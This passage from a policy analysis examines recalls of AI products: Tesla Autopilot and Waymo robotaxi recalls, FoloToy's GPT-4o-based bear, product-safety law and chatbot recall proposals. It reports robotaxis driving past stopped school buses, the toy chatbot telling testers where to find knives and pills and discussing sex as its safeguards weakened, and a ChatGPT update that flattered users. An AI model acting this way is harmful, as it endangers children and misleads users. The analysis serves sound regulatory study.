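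The objection to duplicate reports is strong because the people who fill them in are often the ones who should be repairing the fault. A single form for all the authorities would solve much of that problem. The postponement is harder to justify on the same grounds because, along with the paperwork, it delays the duties to suspend and correct a dangerous system, which a company could carry out without waiting for a technical standard.

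## Recalls of AI products: automated cars and AI toys

Most of the EU AI Act's duties to monitor and repair products do not apply yet, but older laws already provide for recalls of cars and toys. In a *recall*, a company acknowledges a safety defect, or a regulator finds one, and the company must tell owners and provide a remedy. The product need not go back to the maker, and if the fault is in software, the remedy can be an update that a car downloads overnight.

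### How US car recalls work

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Under an order it issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving or driver-assistance system is on, or within 30 seconds of its use. They must report the most serious crashes within five days. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report on 28 January.

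*Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a filing in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on during a fatal crash in Missouri. The published version is redacted, so the public sees less than the regulator does. The order also covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report under it when a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

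Members of the public can fill some of that gap by petitioning NHTSA to investigate. In September 2026 a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones and sent links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later and must now grant or deny the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). California's SB 1119 does not give people who complain about a chatbot a comparable right to a decision.

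An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and may move to an engineering analysis, which involves more data and vehicle tests. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but most companies file one themselves first. If the agency doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a *recall query* and demand more data. California's chatbot laws provide no similar way to check whether a particular repair worked.

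### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout. In June 2022 NHTSA began an engineering analysis of whether Autopilot did enough to make drivers pay attention.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an investigation of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 crashes, which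 killed 14 people.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it while doing too little to keep them attentive, though no part had broken in the usual sense. In its recall report, Tesla acknowledged that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla filed the report on 12 December 2023, 57 days after NHTSA began a series of meetings with the company but 18 months after the engineering analysis began. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars.

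The remedy had five parts. NHTSA's questions about them come from a letter it sent Tesla the following May, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's remedy | What NHTSA questioned or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise the steering has switched off | An optional setting that makes the whole system switch off more noticeably | The setting was off by default in cars already sold, and drivers could change it while driving |
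| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | How this corrected the defect |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching it on | Closer monitoring at that moment | Why Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the checks |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension of Autopilot | How many suspensions there had been |
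| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | Whether the warnings were adequate |

NHTSA opened its recall query in April 2024, when it closed the original investigation. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, including crashes of all three earlier types. Its testers had also covered the camera that watches the driver and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

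The test result is worrying because it concerns the purpose of the recall. The 20 crashes are harder to interpret without knowing how far the cars had driven. If, hypothetically, they had driven 500 million miles on Autopilot, the rate would be four crashes per 100 million miles. That would be half a previous rate of eight, but no improvement if the previous rate was also four. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot, with separate figures for cars with and without the remedy.

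The agency also asked why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall, which dealt with skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. A company that repairs a safety fault in an ordinary update avoids the notices and progress reports that come with a recall. Users may get the repair just as quickly, but the regulator has less chance to check it.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent result for a recall, and it shows the advantage of sending repairs over the internet. But the figure measures how many cars installed the update, not whether their drivers now pay attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

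### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the source of most of the dates below.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
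| 20 August | Waymo issues a software release that reaches most of its driverless cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | The first known case linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports of an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
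| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

Waymo had designed its cars to move out of the way of certain vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. The older feature had not caused this problem before, so the fault came from a combination of changes, as it did with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

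The repair took 56 days from the first known case, including 18 days after the decision to release it. Waymo says its own monitoring identified the first case and that engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events. If so, its monitoring worked reasonably well. But NHTSA was already investigating by the time the committee made its decision. NHTSA suspected that the Atlanta incident was not the only one because, by its figures, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

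Waymo had finished the update 23 days before it filed the recall papers, so the recall itself did not repair any cars. The filing put an account of the cause, with dates, on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. Car recalls require notices to owners, and Waymo owned every affected car, so it did not have to notify anyone else, including the school districts and parents who needed the information more.

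#### Violations after the repair

The Austin school district in Texas used cameras on its buses to document 19 violations by Waymo cars. Its lawyer wrote that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which took until 17 November to reach all of them, but that cannot explain later cases. The district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

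One later case shows how a car can pass a school bus even if the original software fault is gone. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's system prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says there was no crash and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall.

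In its recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the software fault, all of them between 25 September and 14 November. The repair may have done what Waymo described without solving the problem that worried Austin. A recall that defines a defect by its cause can leave out other causes of the same dangerous behaviour, such as a mistake by a person in Michigan, even though the danger to a child crossing the road is the same.

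Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and said its repair had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Austin counted thousands of illegal passes in the school year, and officials told reporters that human drivers committed the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet. But there are far more human drivers, so these totals do not show who is safer per mile. Pausing service for a few hours on school days would have cost Waymo some fares, but it would have protected children while the company looked for the cause of the problem.

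On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents had happened after the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the repair was much longer than the one before it, so incidents could have become less frequent even though most came after the repair. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks between the software's wide release and the end of the repair, and 15 in the following 50 weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3. School holidays and changes in fleet size would also complicate the comparison.

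The real totals are confidential in NHTSA's summary (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. The query was still open in early December and is not a finding that the repair failed.

#### Closed freeway lanes

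Waymo reacted more cautiously to a different fault in autumn 2026. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, although it had not finished the repair.

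According to NHTSA, Waymo had recalled its software earlier in the year because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones, and it had restricted freeway driving then too. The new incidents suggest that the first repair was incomplete or ended too soon, though they may have a different cause. Either way, Waymo could remove the danger by limiting where the cars drove before engineers corrected the software. California also got a result within days through its power over driverless operations, while NHTSA's school bus investigation had lasted more than a year.

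### FoloToy's talking bear

Responsibility can be harder to assign for a toy bear than for a robotaxi. Waymo develops its driving software and owns the cars, whereas the toymaker FoloToy sold a bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer children.

The consumer group PIRG tested the toy bear Kumma and other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published on 13 November 2025. Kumma told testers where to find knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened in longer conversations. OpenAI had already admitted that this could happen in ChatGPT. The testers were adults, and PIRG did not claim that Kumma had injured a child.

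Within about a day of publication, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy withdrew its AI toys from sale and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales before the end of the month, saying it had spent a week reviewing, testing and strengthening its safeguards.

FoloToy responded quickly, but its audit was very short for finding faults that appear late in a conversation. If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 hour-long conversations, a company needs to test about 3,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing it, which would take 75 people a 40-hour week. Automated testers could do it much faster, and a week is enough to block the specific topics PIRG had named. Without published test results, parents could not tell whether FoloToy had done more than block those topics.

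Stopping sales also doesn't affect the bears that families already own. OpenAI's suspension could, because the toy depends on a model that runs on remote servers. The supplier of an ordinary toy part has no such power over toys already sold. But a toymaker may be able to switch to another company's model, and the bear would seem the same to the child even though the new model had different faults.

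PIRG noticed the problem before either company acted on it, and it is not obvious which company should have been looking for it. FoloToy knew that children were using the product, chose its voice and character, and could receive complaints from parents, but it could not retrain GPT-4o. OpenAI understood the model and could detect some dangerous requests in the traffic, but it might not have known that a particular question came from a four-year-old talking to a toy bear.

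The toymaker should probably have the main duty to monitor, because whether an answer is dangerous depends largely on who hears it. An explanation of how matches work is harmless in a chemistry lesson but may be dangerous when a toy gives it to a young child. But a small toymaker cannot monitor its product without help. OpenAI is better placed to require safety tests before it supplies a model for a children's product, warn toymakers about known faults, and tell them before it changes the model. It can also check whether they follow its rules. If each company relies on the other to monitor conversations, neither will find faults in the toy's answers.

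### What general product law requires

In the United States, a company that makes, imports, distributes or sells consumer products must report certain hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). It must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the evidence is unclear, the company can normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

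The duty to report can apply before anyone is injured, so a bear that directs small children to knives and pills could well require a report. Sexual conversation is less clearly reportable, because the law mainly covers death, physical injury and illness. It is also doubtful whether a chatbot on a website is a consumer product, since the statute refers to an "article". The CPSC can order a recall after a hearing, though it usually negotiates one.

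The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is more explicit about modern products, requiring companies to consider a product's connections to other items and any functions that learn or change. A manufacturer that finds its product dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it and tell consumers and the authorities. It must contact affected customers directly if it can identify them, which should be easy for a toy that needs an account. In a recall, consumers can generally choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund.

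The regulation's recitals also mention risks to mental health from connected products, particularly for children. The regulation therefore offers a better basis than US law for acting against a toy that frightens or manipulates a child. It supplements the EU's toy safety rules. Because it defines a product as an "item", there is some doubt about whether it covers a chatbot that comes with no device.

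The gap is clearer in the United Kingdom, where the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new safety rules for products but defines a product as a "tangible item". Ministers can probably use the Act to regulate the chatbot software inside a talking bear, but they cannot use it to recall the same chatbot when a child opens it in a web browser. A bear's small parts are a physical danger, which justifies some different rules, but bad advice about pills is equally dangerous whether it comes from the toy or the browser.

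### Recalls for chatbots

Several people have proposed closing this gap. In *From bans to recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) describes companion chatbots as a threat to public health, especially for children, and proposes that lawmakers shift from bans to recalls. UK parliamentarians also proposed applying recalls to chatbots in November 2026. US attorneys general had asked companies for recall procedures in December 2025.

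Recalls are attractive to lawmakers who find a ban too broad, because adults and children could keep using chatbots while a regulator could make a company withdraw or repair one that proved dangerous. The company would have to describe the fault, say which versions had it and report how many users had received the remedy. Such a public record would have helped people judge many of the repairs by OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

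Waymo defined its defect as a type of behaviour, in certain circumstances, in software released between two dates. A regulator could describe a chatbot fault in the same way, for example as giving suicide methods to users who say they are children. Tesla recalled cars because drivers foreseeably misused a system that worked as designed. These recalls considerably weaken the objection that a chatbot has no fixed defect because, unlike a cracked brake part, which is cracked in every test, it may answer the same question safely 9,999 times and dangerously once.

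The objection is stronger for less clear-cut behaviour. Texas law specifies when a driver must stop for a school bus, and a camera can record whether a car did. But no law defines exactly how much warmth is too much, and the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed about which were desirable. Recalls would therefore work better for dangerous instructions and sexual role play with children than for an attachment that grows over months. A regulator could still set a maximum failure rate on an agreed test, but companies would then train their models to pass that test.

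A repair may also change other behaviour. A model retrained to avoid discussing suicide might refuse to comfort a grieving teenager, and the new fault could affect more people than the old one. Waymo's August release shows that car software has the same problem, yet regulators have not exempted car software from recalls. They accept temporary restrictions, such as those on Waymo's freeway trips, while engineers work on a repair. A chatbot company could likewise switch off memory or remove minors' access until it had tested a new model.

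A regulator would need to test the faulty and repaired versions in about 47,000 conversations each to detect reliably that a repair had halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Automated tests make that practical, but only if the company has kept the faulty version. Chatbot companies also update their products often, and a later update could undo the repair, much as Tesla changed its attention checks after the recall. A recall law for chatbots would need to require companies to keep the faulty version and repeat the tests after each major update.
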